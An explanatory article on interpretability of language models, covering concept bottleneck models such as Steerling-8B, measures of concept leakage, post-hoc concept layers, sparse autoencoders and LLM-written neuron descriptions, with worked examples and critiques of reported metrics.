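A concept loss of 0.002 is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk, and absence is easy to predict. If each chunk had 15 concepts, a model that gave every concept the same probability, 15 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.004. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) has a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text.

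Known concept alignment measures how well a concept's name fits the tokens whose scores its vector raises most, as rated by an LLM judge for a sample of concepts. The average rating of 3.77 means that most names fit reasonably well, but a concept could promote suitable words and still be active in the wrong passages.

Concept contribution is the figure that matters most for explanations, and it is easy to misread. It is

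(|k̂ · Wᵧ| + |û · Wᵧ|) / (|k̂ · Wᵧ| + |û · Wᵧ| + |ε · Wᵧ|)

averaged over many predictions. The numerator includes the unknown concepts. Suppose the named concepts add 1.0 to a token's score, the unknown concepts add 7.8 and the residual adds 1.2. The concept contribution is then 0.88, although the named concepts supplied only a tenth of the score. A model could even get a high value with no named concepts at all.

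A second problem is that the metric uses absolute values, so it measures how large the contributions are rather than how much of the final score they explain. If named concepts add 5, unknown concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1.6, the metric is 0.86, even though the two kinds of concept cancel out and the final score equals the residual.

Morishige measured the missing split on one short sentence, "Python is a popular programming language". Named concepts accounted for between 7% and 18% at each token, and unknown concepts for most of the rest. One sentence is very little evidence, and the test used the February release. But if this sentence is typical, most of the 0.876 comes from concepts that nobody had named when the model was trained. The named concepts were also of mixed quality. The strongest one at "popular" was represented by the words "popular" and "famous", which fit well.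 The strongest one at "Python" was represented by programming terms such as "TypeInfo", which are related but wouldn't explain much to a reader.

Guide Labs's second argument that predictions pass through concepts is that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than the contribution metric because it shows what happens when the calculation is changed. But like the metric, it doesn't separate the named concepts from the unknown ones. Removing only the unknown part would show how well the model can write with the concepts people can read.

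Some unknown concepts can be named later. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) lists the tokens that each unknown concept promotes and looks for a common theme. The concepts identified this way include British spelling, "you" in six languages and broken characters. On Guide Labs' own measure of coherence, unknown concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30, while known ones scored between 0.35 and 0.45. An LLM that rated the top tokens and labels for crispness gave both groups about 7 or 8 out of 10.

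Naming concepts after training helps a reader, but it gives up the advantage Guide Labs claims for its design, that a concept's meaning is fixed before training. These names need the same checks as names for variables in any other model. If most of a prediction depends on concepts named this way, Steerling-8B's explanations are partly built in and partly added afterwards.

### What the concept module costs

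To see whether concepts make a model worse, Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models and ordinary next-token models of various sizes, with and without the concept module. They then fitted curves relating prediction loss to the computation used in training.

In these fits, ten times as much computation reduced the loss of ordinary next-token models by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the reductions were about 11% and 15%. Madsen and colleagues rightly don't conclude from this that concept models improve faster. The concept library is the same size in every model and takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest one, which makes the small concept models unusually bad and the improvement look steeper. At 8 billion parameters, the module's share is only about 4%.

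They describe the penalty as a small, fixed offset. The data support a weaker claim, that the penalty did not grow over the range they tested. The concept models in the sweep covered a roughly 30-fold range of computation, and Steerling-8B used almost 250 times as much as the largest of them. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was fairly good for such a large extrapolation, though it was too low.

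Comparisons with other open models do not isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in data and computation. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six benchmarks, some of them different, after instruction training.

| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
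| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues report that the base model scores within about 10% of its peers, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is consistent with the peers' average of 57.8, but OLMo 2 is almost 16 points ahead of the base model. After instruction training the gap is wider, with Steerling-8B about a quarter below the five peers' average of 45.4. These peers all date from 2023 to early 2025, and current open models are much stronger. The results show that a model with a concept module can be useful at this size, but not how much the module itself lowers performance at 8 billion parameters. Measuring that would require a second model with the same data and training but no concepts.

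The same sweep tested whether larger models become easier to interpret. All four metrics improved with more computation, although they varied a lot between models. In earlier results from Ismail and colleagues, however, the accuracy of concept detection, measured by AUC, stayed flat as models grew.

Steerling-8B's concept contribution and alignment were slightly below what the curves based on total computation predicted. Its independence loss was 1.55, compared with a predicted 2.16, which the paper presents as better than expected. But a second set of curves, which treated model size and training data separately and fitted the small models better, predicted 0.62. By that forecast, the known and unknown parts overlapped far more than expected.

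### Steering by concept

If the model really writes by means of its concepts, changing one should change the text. To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its vector, scaled to a standard length and multiplied by a strength γ, to the activation:

h ← h + γ Kᵢ / ‖Kᵢ‖

They do this at every masked position and at every layer from a chosen one onwards. This changes much more than editing one concept value just before the head. The later layers process the added vector, so the other concept values can also change, and the exact split no longer predicts the effect on the score.

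For 72 random concepts, an LLM judge rated from 0 to 2 how clearly the concept appeared in the text and how well the text read. The comparison method was to include the concept's name and description in the prompt. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after main run | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
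| Concept named in the prompt, after main run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main run, steering made concepts more visible than the prompt did, but the text was much worse. For about a third of the concepts, the concept value stayed near zero however strongly the researchers steered. Building concepts into the model was not enough to make it respond to them, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the model never having been trained with an added concept vector.

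They therefore trained the model to respond to added concept vectors, using about 400 million tokens with concept labels for individual words. One loss, −log kᵢ, rewarded a high value for a concept wherever they had added its vector. The other, −log of the total probability of words typical of the concept, rewarded making those words more likely. In a smaller trial, this training improved steering and barely changed benchmark results.

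The final combined rating of 1.15 is no better than the 1.16 from naming the concept in the prompt, even though that prompt was given to the earlier, weaker version of the model. On this test, steering controls the topic more strongly than prompting but doesn't produce better text. The second loss also makes successful steering weaker evidence about the model's ordinary predictions, because it trains the model to produce a concept's typical words when steered. The model might do this even if the concept had little effect on its unsteered predictions.

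In Morishige's trials, the prompt "When renting an apartment, the most important thing to consider is" normally led to advice about location. With the concept for landlord and tenant law at a weight of 2.0, the model wrote about unpaid rent and eviction instead. At weights of 3.0 or more, the text broke down into repeated tokens. Morishige recommends weights between 1.0 and 1.5.

Suppressing a concept is harder than adding one. A prompt that forbids a topic also mentions it, so a direct method would be valuable. But subtracting a concept's contribution from every token's score raises the probability of tokens that the concept had made less likely. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They solve this by lowering the scores of only the tokens that the concept promotes,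 while also pushing the activation away from the concept.

Guide Labs demonstrates suppression with a description of a computer scientist that assumed the scientist was a man. Suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral, and the company concludes that one can be more confident in using the chatbot for hiring. One rewritten description can't support that conclusion, because a hiring decision could still depend on gender through other concepts or the residual.

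Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that controlling concepts reduced the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than it obtained by fine-tuning a LLaMA model on 10,000 corrective examples. The method suppressed concepts linked to harmful answers and copied the pattern of concept values behind the sentence "I cannot help with that" into the model. Copying this pattern can produce a refusal without identifying which concept made the original answer harmful. The result shows that concept values can control the output, but it doesn't test whether they explain it. Guide Labs says it has only begun to test how reliable the method is.

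## Do the concept values carry more than their names say?

A concept value can control a model's output and still contain information that the concept's name leaves out. Researchers call this leakage if the extra information helps the prediction. Leakage is clearest when the concept should be useless for the prediction. If every restaurant review in a collection mentions food, the correct value of "mentions food" is always 1, so it can't help distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. But the encoder might return values between 0.90 and 0.99 for the positive reviews and between 0.60 and 0.70 for the negative ones. Concept accuracy would be 100% because all of these values are above 0.5, yet a threshold of 0.8 would separate the positive reviews from the negative ones perfectly.

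A linear head can make that cut:

score = 20 × (mentions food) − 16

A value of 0.95 for the food concept gives a score of 3 and a probability of 0.95 that the review is positive. A value of 0.65 gives a score of −3 and a probability of 0.05. The predictions are very accurate, but the explanation attributes them to whether the review mentions food. If a user sets the value for a negative review to 1, which is correct because the review does mention food, the score rises to 4 and the model predicts that the review is positive with a probability of 0.98. Rounding all the values to 1 before they reach the head removes the sentiment information they carry, and the head can then only predict the more common label.

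Koh and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2020, when supplying the correct concept values for x-rays made some of their jointly trained models slightly worse. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, traces the study of leakage to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used highlights on images to examine what a concept encoder responds to, and found that it can be accurate without relying only on features that belong to the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that graded values, such as probabilities, let the head use information about the label or other concepts.

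The oldest remedy is to round each concept value to yes or no before passing it to the model's head. The result is called a hard concept bottleneck model. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this rounding as an ad hoc limit on information. A correct yes/no value can't leak extra information, because it is identical to the concept label. Extra information can get through only as mistakes, for example if the encoder marks food as absent from every negative review, and checking concept accuracy would reveal such mistakes. On three image datasets in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, hard values lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. But rounding also discards legitimate differences of degree, such as between a mild complaint about the price and a furious one.

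### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with two scores from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about a label y before anyone looks at the text, which is 1 bit for two equally common labels. The mutual information I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. If cᵢ is the correct value of concept i and ĉᵢ is the model's value, the concepts-task leakage score is

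CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

It measures how much more the model's value reveals about the label than the correct value would. The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison for a pair of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)))

A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and over its pairs of concepts.

If half the reviews in the food example are positive, the correct value gives no information about the verdict and the model's value gives all of it, so CTL is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum. A second concept, "mentions staff", could also be true of every review, with a model value that also drops for negative ones. If we count each value only as high or low, each of the model's two values can be predicted exactly from the other, while the correct values give no information about each other. ICL is then also 1, so one hidden verdict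 can raise both scores.

Parisini and colleagues report that the scores strongly predict how models behave when someone edits their concepts, and do so better than earlier measures. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) developed another information-based measure and used controlled experiments on synthetic data to check that it follows changes in leakage.

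A low score is still weak evidence that a concept's name is right, because CTL compares only amounts of information. Suppose a variable named "good service" tracks good food, and service and food are equally informative about the star rating. The variable's CTL is then zero, even though its name is wrong. Comparing the variable with human labels for service would expose the mistake. ICL might too, since the variable would share too much information with the one for food.

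Both scores also depend on the concept labels being correct. CB-LLM's correction step adds class information to the training targets, so a layer that reproduced those targets perfectly would have no leakage when measured against them. The scores also measure only the concept values, not whether the head uses them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four kinds of image model. The one with the lowest scores (0.0017 for CTL and 0.0000 for ICL) predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523 and 0.0124.

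Parisini and colleagues identify several causes of leakage. One is weak supervision of the concepts, as when Koh and colleagues gave concept errors very little weight in training. Another is an incomplete list of concepts, which pushes information about the missing ones, such as price, into the values of the others. A third is a head of the wrong form, such as a linear head when one concept's effect depends on another. Slow service may not affect a cheap café's rating but may lower an expensive restaurant's by two stars. A linear head can't represent that, but the encoder can, so training pushes the encoder to compute the combined effect and put it into one of the concept values.

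### Shuffled labels and corrected values

Some tests for leakage only require measuring accuracy. The main such test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffles the concept labels in the training data, giving each image the complete set of labels from another image. Each label stays as common as before and the same combinations occur, but the labels no longer describe the image. After retraining on these labels, a model that predicts through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing.

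On a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, hard concept models scored 1.0% after the shuffle, the same as guessing. The label-free model, from which CB-LLM took its similarity function, scored 65.3% after the shuffle and 64.8% with the proper labels. The accuracy of the properly trained version is therefore no evidence that its concepts match their names, though this doesn't prove that it ignores what they mean.

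The other test keeps the trained model and replaces its concept values with correct ones. If the head uses the concepts as named, its accuracy should rise or stay the same. Correcting all concepts raised a hard concept model's accuracy on the 100 classes from 62.0% to 75.1%. On a simpler dataset with ten classes, correcting 50 of the label-free model's 143 concepts lowered its accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%.

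Leaked information may not explain all of that fall. The label-free model has graded values, so each correction replaced a value with the average for training images that had the same yes/no label. This removes real differences of degree along with any leaked information. The "correct" labels also came from CLIP, a model that compares images with texts, not from people.

### A leakage penalty tested on text

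Most research on leakage uses images, but *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) introduces f-CBM, which uses CLIP and accepts text with or without an image. The researchers first trained an ordinary joint model on news articles with pictures. Concepts that this model detected badly leaked more about the label, and concepts with high CTL tended to have high ICL. They concluded that better concept detection and a direct penalty on CTL might reduce both kinds of leakage.

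The penalty for concept i is

L = ((I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))²

Because of the square, the penalty applies to values that reveal too little about the label as well as to those that reveal too much. Training needs a version of I that changes smoothly with the concept values, so the researchers estimate it as the average of

log(p(ĉᵢ | y) / p(ĉᵢ))

where p(ĉᵢ | y) says how common a value is among texts with the same label and p(ĉᵢ) how common it is overall. In the food example, a value of 0.65 is twice as common among negative reviews as among all reviews, which amounts to 1 bit. The weight of the penalty rises gradually during training, so that it doesn't interfere while the model is first learning the concepts.

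The second change is to the head, where f-CBM passes each concept value through a learned curve instead of multiplying it by a fixed weight, then adds up the results. The curve can level off, so the tenth mention of a championship adds less to the score for sport than the first. The contributions still add up exactly to the score, but a reader has to consult a curve instead of a single weight. Each curve depends on only one concept, so the head can't represent cases where one concept's effect depends on another, as in the example of slow service in cheap and expensive restaurants.

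The table gives the results for AG News, a text-only dataset. Concept error is the typical distance between the model's concept values and the labels. Lower is better in the last three columns.

| Method | Accuracy | Concept error | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without concepts | 90.6% | – | – | – |
| Independent training | 86.6% | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| Label-free model | 91.0% | 1.264 | 0.212 | 0.050 |
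| CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.101 | 0.244 | 0.059 |
| f-CBM | 90.6% | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

Independent training, in which the head learns from the concept labels, keeps leakage low but reduces accuracy by four percentage points. f-CBM recovers those four points but detects concepts slightly less well. CT-CBM does badly on leakage, even though Bhan and Choho worked on both methods. The excess information in its average concept value amounts to about a quarter of the uncertainty about the topic. This supports the suspicion that CT-CBM's search for concepts can stop too early.

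The label-free model's very large concept error is partly an artefact of training with cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the values and so doesn't keep them on the same scale as the labels. f-CBM's very low CTL is expected, because its penalty trains the model to reduce almost the same quantity. Its low ICL is better evidence, because no part of the training targets ICL directly.

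On DBpedia, the other text-only dataset, f-CBM had a CTL of 0.003 and CT-CBM had 0.448, with nearly equal accuracy. These results look less reliable because the published figures for independent training on DBpedia match those for the illustrated news articles to the last digit. A second table also lists an 8.7% increase in CT-CBM's accuracy on DBpedia from f-CBM's components, which is impossible if the accuracy was already 99.3%.

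The researchers tested the components separately on the illustrated news. The curved head reduced the concept error from 0.220 to 0.107 and CTL from 0.208 to 0.145. The penalty reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. They also plotted the values of "athletic performance" for articles about food, music and technology, which have little to do with athletics. Early in training, the values differed clearly between the three topics, but later they were nearly the same.

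The researchers used the same dataset to test editing, replacing concept values with the labels one concept at a time. Only f-CBM kept improving. CT-CBM got worse, as its high leakage would suggest, and the label-free model hardly changed. The independently trained model improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. Its CTL was only 0.027, so low leakage does not guarantee that every correction will help.

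f-CBM lost more accuracy on photographs of 15 bird species with generated descriptions. It identified 79.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 91.3% for CLIP without concepts and 66% to 70% for other concept models. When the 112 attributes leave out information that the network gets from the picture, a penalty on leakage makes it harder for the concept values to encode that information.

### The case for leakage

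Espinosa Zarlenga concludes from losses of this kind that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. The argument begins with what a leak-free model would need. Its concepts C would have to be complete, meaning that once they are known, the input X reveals nothing more about the label Y:

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

A list of animal traits that omits scales is incomplete for recognising reptiles. Nearly every list is incomplete, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can foresee everything that will matter. Lists from language models don't solve the problem, since image models built on them are usually still less accurate than ordinary networks. A head that receives only pure concept values can't use the missing information, however well it learns. Developers must therefore choose between a less accurate model and one that passes extra information to the head, and in surveys people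 tend to put accuracy first.

Concepts can still be useful when their values carry extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this leakage benign if the model's internal representation divides into a part that a user edits and a remainder R that meet two conditions. First, R must contain nearly all the information about the label Y that the input X provides beyond the concepts C, so that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Second, everything a concept reveals about the label must be in the part that the user edits.

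To encourage this, training includes an additional loss:

L_int = average of loss(f(g(x with all concepts set to their correct values)), y)

The model has to predict the label after someone has corrected all its named concepts. The simplest solution is then to use the corrected values and take only the missing information from the remainder. Espinosa Zarlenga offers this as a hypothesis about how networks learn and supports it with experiments on bird photographs.

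In the main experiment, the model received only 22 of the usual 112 concepts, plus 500 unlabelled units. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model that had only the 22 concepts. The two models detected concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%, and correcting concepts improved the predictions. They also weighted the concepts similarly. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for a species were the same in both models. Two copies of the concept-only model with different random starts shared 4.5. Without the additional loss, the overlap fell to 2.0.

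This is a strong case against treating every leak as a failure. A model that is 26 percentage points more accurate, detects concepts just as well and responds better to corrections is more useful for many purposes. Espinosa Zarlenga admits that a user who sees only the concepts can't fully reconstruct how such a model reached its answer, but replies that incomplete concepts can't fully explain any model's answers.

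Concept values can fully explain a model's prediction even when they leave out something that affects the correct label. If a restaurant model uses only food and service, it may wrongly give an overpriced restaurant four stars, but a reader can see that price played no part in the prediction. A model with extra units that aren't tied to named concepts may correctly give three stars because of the price, but its explanation would still mention only food and service, and so would omit a reason for the prediction.

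In the bird experiment, the model with unlabelled units was right and the concept-only model was wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs, so the 22 concepts probably omit something decisive about those birds. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much they omit, because 500 units with small weights can together contribute more than five concepts with large ones.

It also matters where the extra information sits. The unlabelled units are a side channel, so the value for "black wings" can keep its ordinary meaning, and a developer can report how much of the score came from elsewhere. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga also defends, mix the two. They represent each concept by a list of numbers

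e = p e⁺ + (1 − p) e⁻

where p is the probability that the concept is present, and e⁺ and e⁻ are lists computed from the image for "present" and "absent". A user who corrects the concept changes p. Whatever else the lists say about the image stays in place, so the correction works and the prediction remains accurate. But what enters the head under the name "black wings" may include much more than the colour of the wings. Parisini and colleagues found that these models also leak information between concepts, beyond the leakage about the label that their design allows on purpose.

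*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, accepting well-controlled leakage about the label when the concepts are insufficient but considering leakage between concepts always undesirable. This distinction is sensible for explanations because readers can allow for an unexplained remainder if they are told its size, but they can't allow for a "service" value that partly means "price".

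Espinosa Zarlenga does not resolve one objection. The extra information may include accidental patterns in the training data, such as a link between a hospital's name and a diagnosis, and leakage can make corrections much less effective on data unlike the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga replies only that such shortcuts affect all neural networks. But people often choose a concept model to find shortcuts, and these can easily go unnoticed in the unlabelled information.

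### Concept layers fitted after training

The problem is more extreme when developers keep a trained network unchanged, fit a concept layer to its activations and then train a new head. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts of such an image classifier with random strings of letters and, in another test, with terms from Roman law. The classifier still labeled more than 85% of the images correctly on a dataset with 100 classes.

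Simple algebra explains this. If the concept layer and the head are both linear, the prediction is

W₂(W₁a) = (W₂W₁)a = Wa

where a is the activation. The two steps together equal one ordinary linear classifier. Suppose the activation has just two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the original classifier computes 3a₁ + a₂. Someone adds two "concepts", c₁ = a₁ + a₂ and c₂ = a₁ − a₂, and calls them "jurisprudence" and "inheritance". A head that computes 2c₁ + c₂ reproduces the original score exactly. The algebra would be the same under any other names.

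Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) extend this result in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. Even with random weights in the concept layer, a head can recover the activation if the activations vary in only m independent directions and there are at least m concepts. Activations contain hundreds of numbers but often vary in far fewer directions, so a moderate number of meaningless concepts may be enough. One would expect such a layer to give high accuracy, as the label-free model did with shuffled labels.

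Tapli and colleagues propose adding a nonlinear step inside the concept layer, so that the layer and the head no longer collapse into one linear classifier. They report that the choice of concepts then affects accuracy, as it should. This removes one source of leakage but not the others, since the nonlinear encoders Koh and colleagues used could still leak.

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the data where people will use it, which is close to semantic faithfulness. They identify two ways a layer can fail this standard without leakage, so stopping leakage would not be enough to make a layer faithful.

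The first arises when the concept examples come from a different collection. A layer might learn "complains about price" from hotel reviews and then score restaurant reviews, where people complain about price in other words. The researchers adapt a known bound on the resulting error:

error on the task ≤ error on the examples + ½d + Ω + λ

Here d measures how different the two collections are, Ω allows for limited data, and λ is the error that remains even for the best layer that could serve both. Training a classifier to tell the two collections apart gives an estimate of d. If the classifier succeeds easily, the concept values may be unreliable. The bound only limits how large the error can be, so a large d does not prove failure.

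The second failure comes from systematic mistakes in automatic concept labels. Random mistakes can cancel out over many examples, but a labeller that always marks "sky" and "clouds" together trains the layer to represent them as one concept. The researchers developed a measure of how systematic the mistakes are, and their tests on image data confirmed that it can reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy.

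The same reasoning applies to text, where LLMs supply most concept labels. If an LLM marks "slow service" in every angry review that mentions a waiter, the concept layer will learn to detect angry reviews that mention waiters. Rounding the values won't help, and CTL measured against the LLM's labels can still be zero. Only labels from a more reliable source, such as people who have read the reviews, can reveal the mistake.

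## How are concepts found and named inside a model that was not built around them?

Explaining a model that is already in use requires working with the activations it normally computes. A search first finds something to explain, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. A concept explainer, usually an LLM, then names it. The search may find a variable that the model never uses, and the explainer may give a misleading name to one that it does use.

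### Concepts whose removal changes the prediction

To compute a concept activation vector, a user must choose a concept and supply examples of it. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, introduced HI-Concept, which requires neither. It splits a trained text classifier at one layer. The lower part φ turns a text x into the activation φ(x), and the upper part ψ turns the activation into a probability for each label.

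HI-Concept then learns ten directions in the space of activations. A text's concept values measure how strongly its activation points in each direction, with weak values set to zero. A small network rebuilds the activation from these ten numbers, and ψ computes a prediction from the rebuilt activation. If this prediction nearly always matches the original prediction, the ten numbers contain enough information to reproduce the classifier's output.

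Earlier methods mainly trained for that match. Zhao and colleagues use an analogy to explain why this isn't enough. Ice cream sales predict sunburn without causing it, because hot days bring both more ice cream sales and strong sunlight. An activation likewise contains information that correlates with the prediction but isn't used to compute it.

A linear head makes the point exact. If the score is w · a + b, where a is the activation, then moving a by a distance t along a direction v of length 1 changes the score by

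t (w · v)

When v is perpendicular to w, the change is zero, even if v · a perfectly predicts whether a review mentions a waiter.

HI-Concept therefore includes the effect in its training. The impact of concept i on a text is

impact = ψ(activation rebuilt without concept i) − ψ(activation rebuilt with all concepts)

and training rewards concepts with large impacts, whether positive or negative. The table gives results for BERT on AG News. PCA is a standard statistical method that finds the directions in which activations vary most, and ConceptSHAP is an earlier concept method.

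| Method | Agreement with BERT's own predictions | Average impact of a concept | Change in agreement when one concept is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 99.8% | 0.001 | 0.01 points |
| ConceptSHAP | 93.5% | 0.025 | 4.4 points |
| HI-Concept without the impact term | 99.9% | 0.029 | 3.0 points |
| HI-Concept | 99.9% | 0.058 | 10.5 points |

The ten directions found by PCA reproduce nearly all of BERT's predictions, but removing any one of them barely changes those predictions. Adding the impact term to HI-Concept doubles the average impact of removing a concept, with almost no loss of agreement with the classifier's predictions. Across two datasets and three classifiers, HI-Concept had the largest impact in all but one case, where it scored 0.045 and another method scored 0.049.

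HI-Concept's training partly guarantees that its concepts have a high impact. The method also removes concepts from its own reconstruction of BERT's activation, so it measures their effect on a close copy of BERT's calculation. The surest way to get a large impact is to find concepts that restate the labels. Zhao and colleagues report that concepts from BERT's later layers mostly correspond to one label each. One, with the keywords "NBA", "football", "Yankees" and "coach", is effectively the label for sport.

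Even such a concept can help explain a mistake. BERT classified a report on an Olympic basketball game as sport, but the dataset labelled it world news. HI-Concept's top concept highlighted "dream team" and "game", while ConceptSHAP's highlighted phrases such as "as expected" and "on thursday".

In a small study, four people read 100 news items with BERT's predictions and picked up to three words in each that they thought had caused the label. HI-Concept gave these words an average importance of 0.83, and ConceptSHAP gave them 0.41. But they could only say which words they expected to matter, so the study measures plausibility.

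### Thousands of features at once

Ten concepts may do for a classifier with four labels, but a model that writes text needs many more. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder. It turns an activation h into a long list of feature values f and rebuilds the activation from them:

f = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a learned direction. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

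The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activation. The second penalizes every active feature, so most values are zero and each activation becomes a sum of a few directions. An early example split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

When a model has more features than neurons, many different combinations of features could add up to the same activation. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, sparsity makes it possible to tell which combination produced it. If only a few features can be active at once, most of the other combinations are ruled out.

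A sparse autoencoder is trained to preserve everything in the activation, including whatever the later layers ignore, and this training doesn't use the model's prediction. Its features also have no names, so someone still has to work out what each one stands for.

### Describing a neuron and testing the description

An LLM can suggest a name after reading the texts that activate a neuron or feature most strongly. To find out whether the name was any good, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI added a test in 2023, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. Their loop has three steps:

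1. GPT-4 reads text fragments with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short description.
2. In a separate prompt, GPT-4 gets only the description and some text, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones. The closer the match, usually measured as a correlation, the higher the description's score.

Suppose a neuron responds to a sentence from a restaurant review as shown in the first row below, and an LLM has proposed two descriptions of the neuron. The numbers are invented.

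| | We | waited | an | hour | for | soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "waiting" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "lengths of time" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The correlations are 0.88 and 0.87, so this sentence doesn't show which description is better. A sentence such as "The soup simmered for an hour" could, because nobody in it is waiting. The score therefore depends heavily on which texts are in the test.

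The first results were discouraging. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. But a neuron could score low because it had no clear meaning, because its description was poor, or because GPT-4 was bad at predicting numbers from a good description.

Another problem is that a description based on the strongest examples may fit only those. In the intruder tests in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, accuracy stayed high from the strongest activations to the weakest for the features that were easiest to interpret, but fell much more sharply for the others.

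Later methods give the LLM an easier task than producing a number for every token, or test the description in a different way. Tigges and colleagues used several of these methods on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. Their LLM agents ran experiments on each neuron before describing it.

- In detection, a judge reads the description and says whether the neuron will fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time.
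- In simulation, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model worse, and then put activations predicted from the description in its place. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- In input synthesis, an LLM wrote new text from the description. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

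The 95% comes from an easy task, distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text. Given the description "US states", a judge could almost perfectly pick out the passages that activate a neuron for Colorado, since random text seldom mentions any state. The 73% is more impressive, because a vague description would put activations in the wrong places and worsen the model's predictions.

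The survey by Feldhus and Kopf also covers FADE and FIND, two ways of checking descriptions. FADE includes a test of whether strengthening a feature makes the described concept appear in the model's output. FIND is a benchmark of artificial functions whose correct descriptions are known in advance, unlike those of real neurons. Most scoring, though, still tests only whether a description predicts when the neuron fires. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) raises doubt about even that test. It concerns structural shortcuts in the evaluation data, which are patterns that let a scorer do well without using the explanation.

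### What a neuron adds to the output

A description of when a neuron fires covers only half of what it does. In the language models that Shone and Dunlap studied, a neuron in layer l multiplies its activation n by a fixed list of numbers w and adds the result to the running activation h, which the later layers read:

h ← h + n w

The input determines n, while w is the same for every input. The neuron affects a prediction only through this sum.

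Shone and Dunlap read w with the J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. In Llama 3.1 8B they found a neuron that fires in passages about password cracking and in passages about who wrote the Gospels. In both cases it makes "John" more likely as the next word, for the password cracker John the Ripper in one and the writer of the fourth Gospel in the other. Judged by its inputs alone, it looks like one of the neurons with unrelated meanings that discouraged earlier researchers. Its existing automated description doesn't mention John.

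This neuron has its effect when its activation n is negative, so it adds a negative multiple of w. Someone who read w and assumed a positive activation would get the sign of the neuron's contribution wrong.

In a similar example from Cammarata, a neuron for the Titanic often detected that the word "boat" was about to come. It had appeared to have several unrelated functions because the tool analyzed only the words before the activation.

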